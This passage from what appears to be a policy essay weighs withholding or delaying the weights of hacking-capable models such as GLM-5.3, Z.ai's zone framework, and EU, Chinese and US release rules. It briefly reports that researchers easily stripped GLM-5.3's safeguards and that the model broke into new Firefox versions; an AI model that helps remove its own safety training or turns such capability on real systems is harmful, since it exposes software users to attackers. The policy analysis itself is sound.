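The usual reply is that withholding one model achieves little when an equally capable one is available. This is right for a developer about to publish the tenth model. The other nine are already public, so withholding the tenth would prevent at most 2 units of harm, and even less if another company is about to publish a similar model.

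A government that sets a rule before the first release could affect all 20 units, so it should compare a world with the whole series of models to a world without it. But it has to make this decision when the evidence is weakest. If it waits until the tenth release has provided good evidence, a rule can no longer prevent most of the harm that an earlier one could have.

A single government may not be able to prevent the whole series either. The Stimson Center essay argues against restricting access in the United States because open-weight and foreign closed models will soon match the restricted ones, making any restriction temporary. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. A delay helps if defenders use it to fix their systems, as Anthropic's partners did.

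How long a developer can delay attackers by withholding a model's weights depends on how far the model is ahead of the others. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking when its weights came out in late August 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might overtake it, was due in early November. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3, attackers might have had to wait about ten weeks for an equivalent. During six of those weeks, GLM-5.3 broke into every new version of Firefox that researchers tested it on. The delay would therefore have been of some value to Firefox's users, although it is unknown whether any criminal used the model against them.

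### Decisions in 2026

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but only for the two weeks in which its security partners tested the model. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI has a fuller policy for such decisions, which sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, but should stage or restrict the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Open-weight models should reach the stricter zones at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because the developer can't monitor users or withdraw the weights. Developers should also judge a model by what well-resourced attackers could train it to do, not by how it behaves at release.

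By that last standard, the safeguards that Z.ai strengthened during the delay should have counted for little, since Anthropic's researchers easily removed them. The delay probably did more good by letting partners and software maintainers start work before attackers had the weights. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access without assigning it to a zone. It also recommends an overall judgement instead of separate tests for each factor. This lets developers consider the circumstances, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in keeping that discretion, but outsiders can't tell what result would have persuaded it to withhold the weights.

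Governments have mostly relied on process rules. According to the framework, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk" to test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who changes such a model enough becomes responsible for it as a provider. China's cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Prohibitions are hard to enforce once a model has been downloaded. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

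Members of the US Congress have made repeated bipartisan proposals to license only low-risk frontier models for open release, according to an AI Frontiers article. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, as with medicines.

The Trump administration chose a milder measure on 2 June 2026. The Stimson Center essay describes an executive order under which the government screens certain leading models through a new clearinghouse for up to 30 days before release. An open-weight model would then be screened before its weights are published, a step that cannot be reversed. But the US government has little control over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 the day after the White House imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.
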